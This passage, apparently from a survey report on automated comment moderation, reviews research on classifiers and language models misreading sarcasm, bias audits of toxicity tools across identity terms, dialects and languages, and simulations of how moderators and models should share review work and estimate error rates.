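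|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERTurk | 79% | 37% | 15% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 82% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 76% | 42% | 60% |

Sarcasm roughly halved the share of hateful entries that each of the four classifiers caught. The language models still caught most of the sarcastic hateful entries, but they also flagged more than half of the harmless sarcastic ones, often political comments and criticism.

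Metin and Keküllüoğlu trained each classifier five times from different random starting points. At least two-thirds of each classifier's misses on sarcastic hate occurred in all five runs, so chance in training does not fully explain them. The training data is a likelier cause. As *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) points out, people can use sarcasm and metaphor to express hate without profanity, so a classifier trained mainly on openly abusive text has few cues for recognizing it.

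*ParsHate* (2026) reports a similar split in Persian. Its two best fine-tuned models had an F1 of 84 out of 100 on explicit hate, but only 3 and 6 on indirect hate. Cultural and historical references caused the most trouble, followed by sarcasm and figurative language. Indirect hate made up 7% of the hate in the dataset but about 22% of the hate GPT-5 missed, so GPT-5 was roughly three times as likely to miss it as hate in general. GPT-5 also produced more false positives on figurative language.

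Both datasets concern hate speech, and *SarcasTraps* leaves out attacks on individuals, so these rates may not apply to personal attacks. The direction of the error can also change. On the YouTube comments, GPT-4.1 missed a good deal of sarcastic ridicule but wrongly flagged under 4% of harmless comments. The subject and the prompt probably matter as much as the type of model.

### Do sarcasm tests predict these errors?

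According to *RAM-SD* (2026), language models perform best on tests of sarcasm detection, but they are sensitive to the wording of the prompt and weak on cultural nuance. They do much worse when they have to name the kind of sarcasm. Gao and colleagues tested five models on 690 lines of dialogue, using labels for seven types of sarcasm and one for "not sarcasm". The most accurate model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled 57% of the lines correctly when told to reason step by step.

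The model did far worse on the types of sarcasm most likely to hurt someone. It recognised 10% of polite sarcasm, such as "Wow, what an interesting outfit you've chosen", and 25% of obnoxious sarcasm. People matched the agreed label for 57% of the polite lines and 67% of the obnoxious ones. A prompt that made the model compare emotions raised its results to 33% and 39% respectively, but its accuracy on lines without sarcasm fell from 91% to 66%. Newer models have since replaced all five and may well do better.

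*Small Wins Big* (2026) tests models on sentences that mix Hindi and English, which they must label either "Sarcastic" or "Non-Sarcastic". A model could label every sentence correctly without distinguishing a joke at the writer's own expense from an insult to somebody else, which is the distinction a moderator needs.

Of the 201 sarcastic entries in *SarcasTraps*, 94 were hateful, so a program that detected sarcasm perfectly and flagged all of it as hateful would have a precision of 47%. On the same entries, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 57% and Llama 53%, which is not much better.

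Metin and Keküllüoğlu did not ask the models whether an entry was sarcastic, so we can't tell from their results whether a model missed the sarcasm or noticed it and misjudged the point. Noticing sarcasm and judging its point are probably related abilities, because information about irony helped a model detect abuse in work they cite by Frenda and colleagues (2023). But a high score for detecting sarcasm is weak evidence that a model will moderate sarcastic comments well.

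### Whether a person should always decide

Jigsaw and the Coral Project both advised sites to keep people in charge of moderation, and sarcasm is perhaps the clearest reason to do so. A moderator can open the thread, read two users' earlier exchanges and recognise an in-joke. Wei and colleagues found that reading the original thread sometimes helped with borderline comments.

Human review works well for jokes that software wrongly flags, but it does little about veiled insults that software misses, because the software doesn't add them to the moderators' queue. A sarcastic "Great argument!" gets a low score, so nobody will review it unless a reader reports it or a moderator happens to be reading the discussion.

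People also disagree about these comments. Wulczyn and colleagues suggested that a comment may have no single true label, because people can judge it differently. In a check by Wei and colleagues, two annotators gave the same label to 96 of 100 comments, with a kappa of 0.69. These figures imply that at least one annotator saw an attack in only about nine comments, and that the two disagreed on four of those. Working moderators disagree too, so sending a comment to a person doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

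Discussion can resolve many of these disagreements. The *SarcasTraps* annotators first labelled the entries separately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 for hate speech and 0.66 for sarcasm. After discussing their differences, they agreed on all but five entries. Moderators rarely have time for this. Wei and colleagues' annotator labelled about 600 comments an hour, or one every six seconds. A site that wants its moderators to judge sarcasm better than the software does will probably have to give them more time per comment and a colleague to consult.

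## Audits of who is wrongly flagged

Misread sarcasm probably affects many kinds of commenter, but other false positives fall mostly on particular groups. Early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave a high toxicity score to the harmless sentence "I am a gay man". A site that used one of them could have repeatedly held back comments from gay readers who mentioned their sexuality in passing.

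### How an identity word becomes a warning sign

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the share was the same in the training data, the chance that a comment containing "gay" was toxic was

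0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 = 58%

The presence of the word alone thus raised the probability that a comment was toxic from about 10% to nearly 60%, and treating it as a warning sign reduced the model's errors in training. The same calculation gives 48% for "queer", 38% for "homosexual" and 19% for "muslim". "Heterosexual" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than in other comments.

The classifier, a neural network, could in principle have used the surrounding words to recognise a harmless sentence, but it had too few harmless examples to learn from. Short sentences are especially likely to be wrongly flagged because they contain few other words for the model to use. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reports that toxicity classifiers labelled "Some people are gay" toxic but "Some people are straight" non-toxic.

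To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues put about 50 identity words into template sentences. "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" is harmless whatever the word, and "I am a [identity] person and I hate your guts and think you suck" is always toxic. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For each word, the researchers compared the false-positive rate with the rate for the whole set, then added up the gaps:

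sum of |overall false-positive rate − false-positive rate for the word|

They then retrained the classifier with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. They added enough passages of each length that each word's share of toxic examples matched the rest of the data. They didn't label every passage, since a check of 1,000 found 99.5% to be harmless. They trained a control model with 4,620 random passages instead.

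| Model | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on templates | Sum of false-positive gaps | Sum of false-negative gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.1 | 36.7 |
| Random passages added | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.7 | 36.9 |
| Chosen passages added | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.9 | 30.7 |

The chosen passages reduced the false-positive gaps by 29% with almost no loss of accuracy, while the random ones did not help. But the method only works for words that someone has listed.

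### A good AUC with a bad threshold

The three models have nearly the same AUC on ordinary comments, so that figure would not have revealed the problem. A toy example shows why. Of 100 comments, 10 are attacks and 10 mention a particular group.

| Comments | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, group not mentioned | 82 | 0.40 or less |
| Attacks, group not mentioned | 4 | 0.70 |
| Attacks, group not mentioned | 4 | 0.90 |
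| Harmless, group mentioned | 8 | 0.80 |
| Attacks, group mentioned | 2 | 0.95 |

The model scores the harmless comment above the attack in only 32 of the 900 possible pairs, so its AUC is an excellent 0.96. Yet a threshold of 0.6 flags all eight harmless comments about the group and none of the other 82 harmless comments. Raising the threshold to 0.85 avoids flagging those eight but misses four of the ten attacks.

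Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, split AUC into three measures that expose this:

- Subgroup AUC compares attacks that mention the group with harmless comments that mention it. In the example, all 16 pairs are in the right order, giving 1.0.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares attacks that don't mention the group with harmless comments that do. Only 32 of the 64 pairs are in the right order, giving 0.5. A low value means false positives for the group.
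- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmless comments that don't mention the group with attacks that do. Here it is 1.0. A low value means missed attacks.

Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw compared the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, for which Jigsaw had used the remedy of adding harmless examples to the training data. On the template sentences, BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". Subgroup AUC was at least 0.98 for both words in both versions, so someone using that metric alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

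A further measure, the average equality gap, compares the scores of harmless sentences containing the word with those of other harmless sentences. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 is ideal. For "gay" it fell only from 0.48 to 0.47. When a harmless sentence containing "gay" was paired with another harmless sentence, the sixth version still scored the one with "gay" higher about 97% of the time. It improved by scoring these sentences above fewer real attacks.

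Dixon and colleagues point out that the harm from such a shift depends on how the site uses the scores. If software removes everything above a threshold, people will find it harder to discuss subjects that involve the word "gay". If moderators check every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing the word appear sooner and other people's comments appear later. If the site publishes each batch of comments all at once, the shift may make no difference to the writers.

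Results were less encouraging on real comments than on templates. Borkan and colleagues collected 1.8 million comments with toxicity labels and had annotators mark the identities mentioned in 450,000 of them. Annotators called 28% of the comments about gay people toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The sixth version of Jigsaw's model did better than the first on comments under 100 characters, but the improvement was much smaller across comments of all lengths. Results did not improve for short comments about black or Asian people, and Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those groups.

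### Dialect

All these tests concern the people a comment mentions. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) instead studied the people who write the comments. They used a program that estimates dialect from a tweet's words to identify tweets in African American English, a dialect used by many but not all Black Americans. They then trained a classifier on each of two Twitter datasets and compared its errors on these tweets with its errors on tweets in "white-aligned" English.

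| Error | Dataset | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled "offensive" | 25,000 tweets | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Wrongly labelled "abusive" | 100,000 tweets | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Wrongly labelled "none" | 25,000 tweets | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Wrongly labelled "none" | 100,000 tweets | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers were too strict with tweets in African American English and too lenient with tweets in the other dialect. In the larger dataset, some of the tweets that the classifiers wrongly labelled "none" were spam rather than abuse. The rate of 46.3% would probably not carry over to a comment section, because annotators had called 77% of the tweets in the smaller dataset offensive. The figures in the table are accurate only if the annotators' labels are correct. If the annotators called too many harmless tweets in African American English offensive, the true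 disparity would be larger.

In a second test, Sap and colleagues applied the classifiers to 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had reported their race, so the test did not rely on guessing dialect. The classifier trained on the smaller dataset gave tweets by African American participants an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white participants. This difference shows bias only if the two groups' tweets were equally offensive on average, which the researchers assumed.

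Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, at 95%. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias with every one, so the problem does not come from one badly made dataset.

### Reclaimed slurs

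Some groups use words among themselves that would be insults from an outsider. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens, who often trade mock insults to cope with hostility. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts received higher toxicity scores than white nationalists' accounts. This may be partly because white nationalists can express their views politely, in which case the result reflects missed hate as much as false positives.

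In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) tested reclaimed slurs more systematically. After interviewing 21 staff members of organisations that deal with online hate, they wrote 3,728 short test sentences of 29 types, 11 of which resemble hate but are harmless. They ran the sentences through two versions of the transformer BERT, trained on different datasets, and two commercial services, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. For Perspective, they used the identity-attack score with a threshold of 0.5.

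| Share classified correctly | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, e.g. "I live with two [identity]" | 21% | 59% | 84% | 100% |
| Positive, e.g. "I love [identity]" | 22% | 53% | 54% | 100% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 40% | 33% | 28% | 19% |
| Negated hate, e.g. "No [identity] deserves to die" | 13% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| All hateful sentences | 76% | 66% | 90% | 9% |

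SiftNinja flagged none of the neutral or positive sentences, but this is little evidence of accuracy because it let almost everything through, including 91% of the hate. In December 2020, Perspective correctly left most neutral statements unflagged, but it flagged nearly half of the positive ones and almost all the sentences that negated a hateful statement. It also flagged all 51 reclaimed uses of the n-word and two slurs for gay men. The only reclaimed slurs it got right were uses of the other two words tested, "queer" and "bitch".

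HateCheck also found that the first BERT model correctly classified only 35% of the template sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% for the other six groups. Most of these sentences were hateful, so the model was mainly missing attacks on women. Perspective classified close to 80% correctly for every group.

Because HateCheck's test sentences are short and artificial, the percentages show where a model is weak but don't predict how often those weaknesses would cause errors on a working site. A site looking for personal attacks would also have to relabel some of the sentences. For example, HateCheck counts "You make me sick" as harmless because it targets a person and not a protected group.

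Less is known about how often detectors wrongly flag reclaimed slurs outside English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the HateCheck tests to ten languages but leaves out the sentences with reclaimed slurs, because the slurs have no direct equivalents in most of those languages.

### Different languages, different scores

A site with readers in several countries may apply the same toxicity threshold to all their comments. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective gave German text higher toxicity scores than text in other languages. In a random sample of 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries, the median toxicity score was 0.075 in the German-speaking countries and about 0.023 elsewhere.

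To test whether German speakers were simply ruder, the researchers machine-translated German and Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored them again. The German tweets' median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Machine translation can soften insults, but that does not easily explain the drop, because the Italian scores hardly changed. A few exact values also accounted for more than 10% of all the German scores, which suggests a fault in the model.

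The medians are all far below any likely threshold, so the number of tweets above the threshold shows the effect on moderation more clearly. On average, a site would have moderated four times as many tweets in German as in English translation.

Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) found in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* that Perspective could also be too lenient with words common in India. "Motherfucker, let it go!" scored 0.97, but the same sentence with the Hindi equivalent, "madarchod", scored 0.10. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. A site using these scores could therefore have flagged a harmless remark about Tamils and missed a real insult in Hindi.

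The researchers found such words by searching 73 million tweets from seven countries for terms that were unusually common in one country's tweets that Perspective scored highly. They put each term into 33 template sentences to measure how much it changed the score, then asked people from that country how offensive the term was. In India, words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised the scores, but raters found this group of words no more offensive than a group that barely changed the scores. Nigerian raters did find the corresponding group more offensive, although it included words such as "feminist" and "africans". Outsiders compiling a list of harmless words would have missed this difference between the two countries.

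### Who labels the comments, and with what instructions

The Wikipedia study left open how much a classifier would change if other people supplied the labels. Sap and colleagues studied a related question by varying the instructions they gave crowdworkers for labeling 1,351 tweets. Different workers completed each version of the task. One version gave the tweet's likely dialect, and another asked workers to consider the writer's likely race.

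| Could a tweet in African American English offend anyone? | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
| Dialect given | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| Likely race considered | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |

The tweets were the same in all three versions, so the added information changed the labels. When Sap and colleagues asked whether a tweet offended the workers themselves, only the version about race made a significant difference. The experiment can't show which labels were right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers also didn't train a classifier on the new labels to see whether its errors became more equal.

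Annotators' backgrounds and beliefs also matter, especially for borderline comments, according to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite. Jigsaw did not document who Perspective's annotators were, so although outsiders can measure how often Perspective flags comments in a dialect, they can't establish whether the cause was the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments. Each cause needs a different remedy. Recruiting more Black annotators, for example, would do little about a training set in which a word hardly ever appears harmlessly. That training set would need more harmless examples, which would do little good if annotators misread them.

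### Whether newer systems do better

The simplest error, flagging a neutral mention of a group, became less common between Perspective's first version and the HateCheck tests of late 2020. Other disparities lasted longer. Nogara and colleagues still found inflated scores for German text in late 2023. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit, led by Hartmann, in which Perspective missed too much hate against marginalised groups. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its documentation also warns of bias "towards already vulnerable minority groups".

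Language models also wrongly flag harmless writing. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes research by Dorn and Kezar, who found that language models routinely mislabelled queer writers' reclaimed slurs as harmful. The 2025 audit of Twitch's AutoMod also found that it blocked most harmless uses of sensitive words in some tests.

Some of the bias may have passed from the old tools to the new ones. Developers, including Google and DeepMind, used Perspective to remove toxic text before training language models. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this removed a disproportionate amount of African American English and LGBTQ writing, leaving the models worse at understanding both. Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much of any current model's error comes from filtering.

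None of these audits covers the language models that sites can use at the end of 2026. Yue and Vance's finding that "you" triggers false positives doesn't show whether the models also treat dialects unequally. A site could find out by swapping identity words or dialect forms in its own harmless comments and comparing the scores. If it adds a sentence about reclaimed slurs to its written policy, it should repeat the test.

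### The reply that moderators are biased too

People have prejudices too, so a biased classifier might still be fairer than the moderators it assists. This argument has some merit for dialect. Sap and colleagues found that annotators' "offensive" labels correlated with African American English at 0.42 in one dataset, before any classifier was trained on them. Moderators who don't know the dialect could well make the same mistake.

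The reply is much weaker for identity words. The main cause of those errors was an unbalanced collection of comments, and a person doesn't need thousands of harmless examples to understand "I am a gay man". In HateCheck, at least four of five annotators chose the intended label for 99.4% of the sentences originally written, including the reclaimed slurs on which no system got more than 40% right. But Röttger and colleagues wanted clear cases, and their annotators were trained and had no queue to clear.

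Crowdworkers and trained annotators are not working moderators, and none of these studies compared moderators' errors with a classifier's, by group, on the same comments. Even equal error rates would have different effects, because a classifier repeats the same error on every site that uses it, while moderators on one team may have different prejudices and can overrule each other's bad decisions.

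## Simulations of a shared workload between model and moderator

Moderators can correct a classifier's mistakes only in the comments they read, and on a busy site they have time for only a small share. Several teams have run simulations to find out which comments moderators should read. A model scores a set of labelled comments, the researchers pass some of them to a simulated moderator, and the known labels serve as the moderator's decisions.

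### An uncertain middle band

Gazzetta, a Greek sports news site, had two full-time moderators, who rejected about a third of comments. Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos used 1.6 million of the site's comments to test a system with two thresholds (*Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation*, 2017). The software publishes a comment that scores below the lower threshold, rejects one that scores above the upper threshold, and sends everything in between to a moderator. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.95, for instance, "Only an idiot would believe that, Martin", which scored 0.91, would go to a moderator.

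Moderators were baffled when the researchers asked them to set the thresholds, but could easily say what share of comments they had time to check, such as 20% a day. The researchers therefore asked for that share and used a program to find the thresholds. The program tries each possible lower threshold, sets the upper one so that the chosen share of past comments falls between the two, and keeps the pair with the highest precision for the automatic decisions. It gives more weight to precision among accepted comments, because moderators worried more about publishing abuse than about rejecting harmless comments.

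For one test, five annotators labelled 1,500 comments afresh, because Gazzetta sometimes told its moderators to be stricter than usual.

| Share decided by software | Accepted comments that were acceptable | Rejected comments that deserved rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 88% |
| 100% | 92% | 48% |

When the software decided every comment, more than half of its rejections were wrong. The figures imply that it wrongly rejected about 270 comments and wrongly accepted 80, for a total of 350 errors in 1,500 comments. When it decided only half, it made between 30 and 90 errors, but people had to read the other 750. On the Wikipedia attack data, both figures stayed at 94% or above with no human review, so the value of leaving a wide middle band to moderators depends heavily on the site.

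Fixed thresholds also don't change with the number of comments already waiting. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose sending a post to a person only if the expected harm of an automatic decision outweighs the delay that one more post would cause. They estimate the delay from the number of similar posts in the queue. A site using this rule would send moderators only the riskiest comments just after a football match, but on a quiet morning it could also send many that a fixed band would have left to the software. In their simulations, the rule did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

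### Ranking by toxicity or by uncertainty

Without a middle band, moderators usually work down a list in order of toxicity score, *p*. Kivlichan and colleagues compared this order with one based on the model's uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at a score of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. The two orders treat the same five comments quite differently:

| Score *p* | *p*(1 − *p*) | Place by toxicity | Place by uncertainty |
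|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 5 | 5 |

In this simulation, the model's own decision stands for every comment that the moderator doesn't read. Reading a comment therefore helps only if the model would have got it wrong. The researchers call the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong the review efficiency, and show that

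combined accuracy = model accuracy + review capacity × review efficiency

A comment gets the right decision if the model was right, or if the model was wrong and the moderator read the comment. The share of comments that the moderator corrects is the share the moderator reads multiplied by the model's error rate on those comments.

Suppose a model is right about 92% of 1,000 comments, and a moderator has time for 100 of them. If the model was wrong about 40 of those 100, the review efficiency is 0.40, and the combined accuracy is

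0.92 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.96

The moderator has cut the number of errors from 80 to 40. If the moderator reviewed 100 comments picked at random, they would find only about eight errors, and accuracy would rise to 0.928.

The model accuracy in this example is close to that of the real classifier, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia comments, but the efficiency of 0.40 is an assumption. Kivlichan and colleagues tried review capacities from 0.1% to 20% and several ways of estimating the model's uncertainty. Ranking by uncertainty instead of toxicity raised review efficiency by over 30 percentage points, but it raised the combined AUC, which measures the ranking after the moderator's corrections, by only about 0.01.

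These results are compatible because the moderator reads so few comments. With a capacity of 1%, a moderator who gains 30 points of efficiency corrects only three more comments in every 1,000. The classifier's AUC on Wikipedia was already 0.97, which also left little room for improvement. Even so, changing the order of review improved the combined AUC there more than any change to the model did.

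The efficiency advantage of ranking by uncertainty did not hold at every capacity. With ordinary training, ranking by toxicity gave better combined accuracy on Wikipedia once the moderator could read more than about 10% of comments. On news comments, it became more efficient at a capacity of about 2%. The researchers attribute this to the classifiers making more false positives than false negatives, so that a moderator who reads far enough down a list of high scores finds many mistakes. Ranking by uncertainty still gave the higher combined AUC at every capacity they tested.

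### When only a person may remove a comment

The simulation lets software remove comments that nobody has read. Many sites don't allow that, and on those sites it can be better for moderators to read the likeliest attacks first, which is the opposite of the simulation's order. If ten comments each have a 95% chance of being an attack and ten others each have a 50% chance, a moderator with time to read only ten would find an average of 9.5 attacks in the first group and 5 in the second.

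| | Reads the ten at 95% | Reads the ten at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Software may remove: expected wrong decisions | 5 | 0.5 |
| Only a person may remove: expected attacks left up | 5 | 9.5 |

If software may remove comments, it can remove the ten likely attacks itself, with about one mistake in 20, so the moderator should read the doubtful comments. On a site where only a person may remove a comment, unread attacks stay up, so a moderator who reads the doubtful comments leaves nearly all the likely attacks in place. Ranking by toxicity is the natural choice for such a site. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that the site could also send moderators a mixture of high-scoring and uncertain comments, but they didn't test this.

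### Moderators who make mistakes

The simulated moderator is always right. To see how much this matters, suppose the moderator in the earlier example gets 20% of the 100 reviewed comments wrong, whether or not the model was right about them.

| | Comments reviewed | Moderator always right | Moderator wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model was wrong | 40 | 40 corrected | 32 corrected |
| Model was right | 60 | None made worse | 12 made worse |
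| Net gain in correct decisions | | 40 | 20 |

The combined accuracy is now 0.94 instead of 0.96, so half the gain has gone. In general,

gain = review capacity × (review efficiency − moderator's error rate)

Review improves accuracy only if the moderator makes fewer errors than the model on the comments the moderator reads. If comments were picked at random, the efficiency would be only 0.08, and this moderator would reduce accuracy from 0.92 to about 0.91.

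An error rate of 20% is plausible for difficult comments. When annotators relabelled the Greek comments, pairs of them agreed on 81% of the labels on average. If each annotator made mistakes independently and at the same rate, that rate would be about 10%, but this is an average over all the comments, including the easy ones. Ranking by uncertainty selects comments that are hard for the model, and many of these are probably hard for people too. The advantage of uncertainty ranking is therefore likely to be smaller than in the simulation, though only experiments with real reviewers can show by how much.

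### A model on an unfamiliar site

The classifier that Kivlichan and colleagues trained on Wikipedia had an AUC of 0.973 on other Wikipedia comments, but only 0.780 on a million news comments. On Wikipedia, a harmless comment outscored a toxic one in less than 3% of pairs, compared with 22% on the news sites. (The paper's text describes the fall as about 0.28, but its table of results gives 0.19.)

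The problem did not show in the accuracy, which rose from 92.3% to 96.3% because toxic comments were rarer on the news sites. A program that never flagged anything would have been about 97.5% accurate there.

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, also found a loss, though a smaller one, after scoring 435 news comments with two versions of Detoxify. The version trained on Wikipedia comments had an AUC of 0.88, and the one trained on this collection of news comments had 0.97. Some of the test comments were probably in the second version's training data, so the true gap may be narrower.

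In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a multilingual classifier on one set of English tweets and tested it on a second dataset in English, French and Arabic. Performance fell much more when the dataset changed within English than when the language changed. Datasets can differ in their topics, their definitions of offensive language and their mix of comments, and all of these can contribute to the drop. Only 12% of the English test comments in the second dataset were inoffensive, compared with about two-thirds of the training tweets, and the researchers concluded that this difference in the proportion of inoffensive comments mattered more than the language.

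Further training on a few hundred labelled comments from the new source helped, but it made the classifier worse on the original tweets. This drop in performance was four to nine times as large as when the researchers trained on old and new examples together. The drop matters little to a site that uses its own copy of a model, but a company that runs one model for many publishers should keep the old examples in its training data.

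Ranking by uncertainty won't reveal all the mistakes on a new site, because a model can be confidently wrong. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that this can happen with reclaimed slurs and with replies that oppose hate. If such a comment scores 0.98, it goes near the bottom of a queue ranked by uncertainty, and software allowed to remove comments would delete it before a moderator read it.

### When a language model should defer

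Language models can also rate their own confidence, and recent studies have tested whether sites can use these ratings to decide which comments moderators should read. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six open-weight models, all since superseded, on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. The items include chatbot prompts and descriptions of immoral acts as well as offensive remarks, and half are harmful, so the error rates wouldn't apply to a comment section.

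All six models were overconfident. Even so, sending moderators the half of the comments on which a model was least confident reduced its error rate on the other half in every case. For Gemma-2-9B, the error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo-2-7B still misclassified 24.7% of the remaining comments because it made many of its mistakes with high confidence.

Hu could correct much of the overconfidence by dividing each model's log-odds by a constant chosen from labelled examples. This makes the probabilities more accurate but doesn't change how the comments rank by confidence, so a site that sends moderators the half the model is least confident about would send the same comments as before.

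A second model can sometimes produce a better order for review. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when a language model's moderation decision was wrong. Its inputs included the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model had answered that the evidence or the policy was inconclusive. For GPT-4o-mini on about 900 test items, the small model sent 148 to people, compared with 331 under the cheapest simple confidence rule. The estimated cost of errors and reviews fell from $132 to $38.

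With no human review, the cost would have been $127, which is less than with the simple rule. These costs are based on the assumptions that a review costs 64% as much as an error and that the reviewer is always right. The method also needs labelled examples to learn from, about 3,500 in this test, and on a second dataset, of short videos, it didn't reduce the cost for every language model. Asking the language models to reason step by step didn't help, because it made them more confident without making their confidence more reliable.

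Mazzoni and Failla also found that how useful confidence is depends on the model. Jev's confidence was useful for choosing comments for human review in several of their tests, while Laya's was a poorer guide to its errors. Instead of relying on confidence, a site can check whether a model's decision is stable. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) describes a system that judges the same content in plain English and in a mixture of languages, and sends it to a person if the two decisions differ.

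The analysis so far treats a missed attack and a wrongful removal as equally bad. Yadav ran a simulation that assigns a penalty of 5 to a miss, 1 to a wrongful removal and 0.5 to a human review. If a comment has probability *p* of being toxic, the expected penalty is 5*p* for leaving it up and 1 − *p* for removing it. The software chooses the option with the lower expected penalty, and a review is worthwhile only if that penalty is more than 0.5.

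| Probability of being toxic | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Saved by a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 | −0.25 |
| 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 4.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

When a comment has a 0.5 probability of being a personal attack, removing it automatically has the same expected loss as sending it to a moderator, so review has no benefit. Review helps most at a probability of about 0.17, where leaving the comment up and removing it have about the same expected loss. On 142,658 news comments, sending moderators the comments with calibrated probabilities nearest 0.5 did slightly worse than choosing comments at random. Ranking comments by the expected loss of the automatic decision did clearly better than either.

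The model's uncalibrated scores worked just as well, but by luck. The model flagged comments too readily, and a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to a calibrated probability of 0.24, which is fairly close to 0.17. With other costs or another model, the two values could be far apart. A site with unequal costs should therefore calibrate its scores and rank comments by expected cost.

Some sites may instead want moderators to decide the comments that readers would disagree about, such as satire. The model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying these. Another method asked the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult or a threat, and measured how uncertain its answers were. This worked much better, with an AUC of 0.75. On hate speech from another platform, the same method was barely better than chance (0.52), so a site would have to test its questions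 on its own comments.

### Estimating a site's own error rates

A site can't choose sensible thresholds or costs without knowing how often its model is wrong, and the comments in its review queue are a misleading sample. Lykouris and Weng point out that people label only the comments the model sends them. If the model never sends a certain kind of veiled insult, the site never learns that the model is missing it. Their solution includes sending some posts to people mainly to get labels that will improve later decisions.

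Wei and colleagues explain how to measure the errors with small samples, for platforms that must report the accuracy of their automated tools under the EU's Digital Services Act. They recommend reporting precision and recall. To illustrate, they applied a filter built from ten words to 1.7 million news comments. It was nearly 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments.

Precision is easier to estimate than recall. Suppose a site's software flags 1,000 of 100,000 comments in a month. Moderators check a random 200 of the flagged comments and find that 120 are attacks, so precision is about 60% and the software has caught about 600 attacks.

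For recall, the site also needs to know how many attacks the software missed, so people have to label some of the 99,000 unflagged comments. If they find 8 attacks in a random sample of 2,000, or 0.4%, the software has missed about 396 in all. Recall is then

600 ÷ (600 + 396) = 60%

This estimate is rough because it depends on eight comments. By chance alone, the true number of missed attacks could easily be as low as 170 or as high as 780, which would put recall between 43% and 78%.

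The rarer the missed attacks, the more labels the site needs. To have a 95% chance of estimating a share *p* to within a fifth of its true value, it needs about

96 × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

labels from a random sample. That is about 860 if 10% of the unflagged comments are attacks, 9,500 if 1% are, and 96,000 if 0.1% are. Even at six seconds a comment, 9,500 labels would take about 16 hours.

Stratified sampling can reduce the work. It means labelling some comments from each band of scores and weighting each band's results by its size. For example, moderators could label 1,000 comments from the lowest-scoring 90% of the 99,000 and another 1,000 from the rest.

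| Band | Comments | Attacks found in 1,000 | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scores | 89,100 | 1 | 89 |
| Higher scores | 9,900 | 31 | 307 |
| Total | 99,000 | | 396 |

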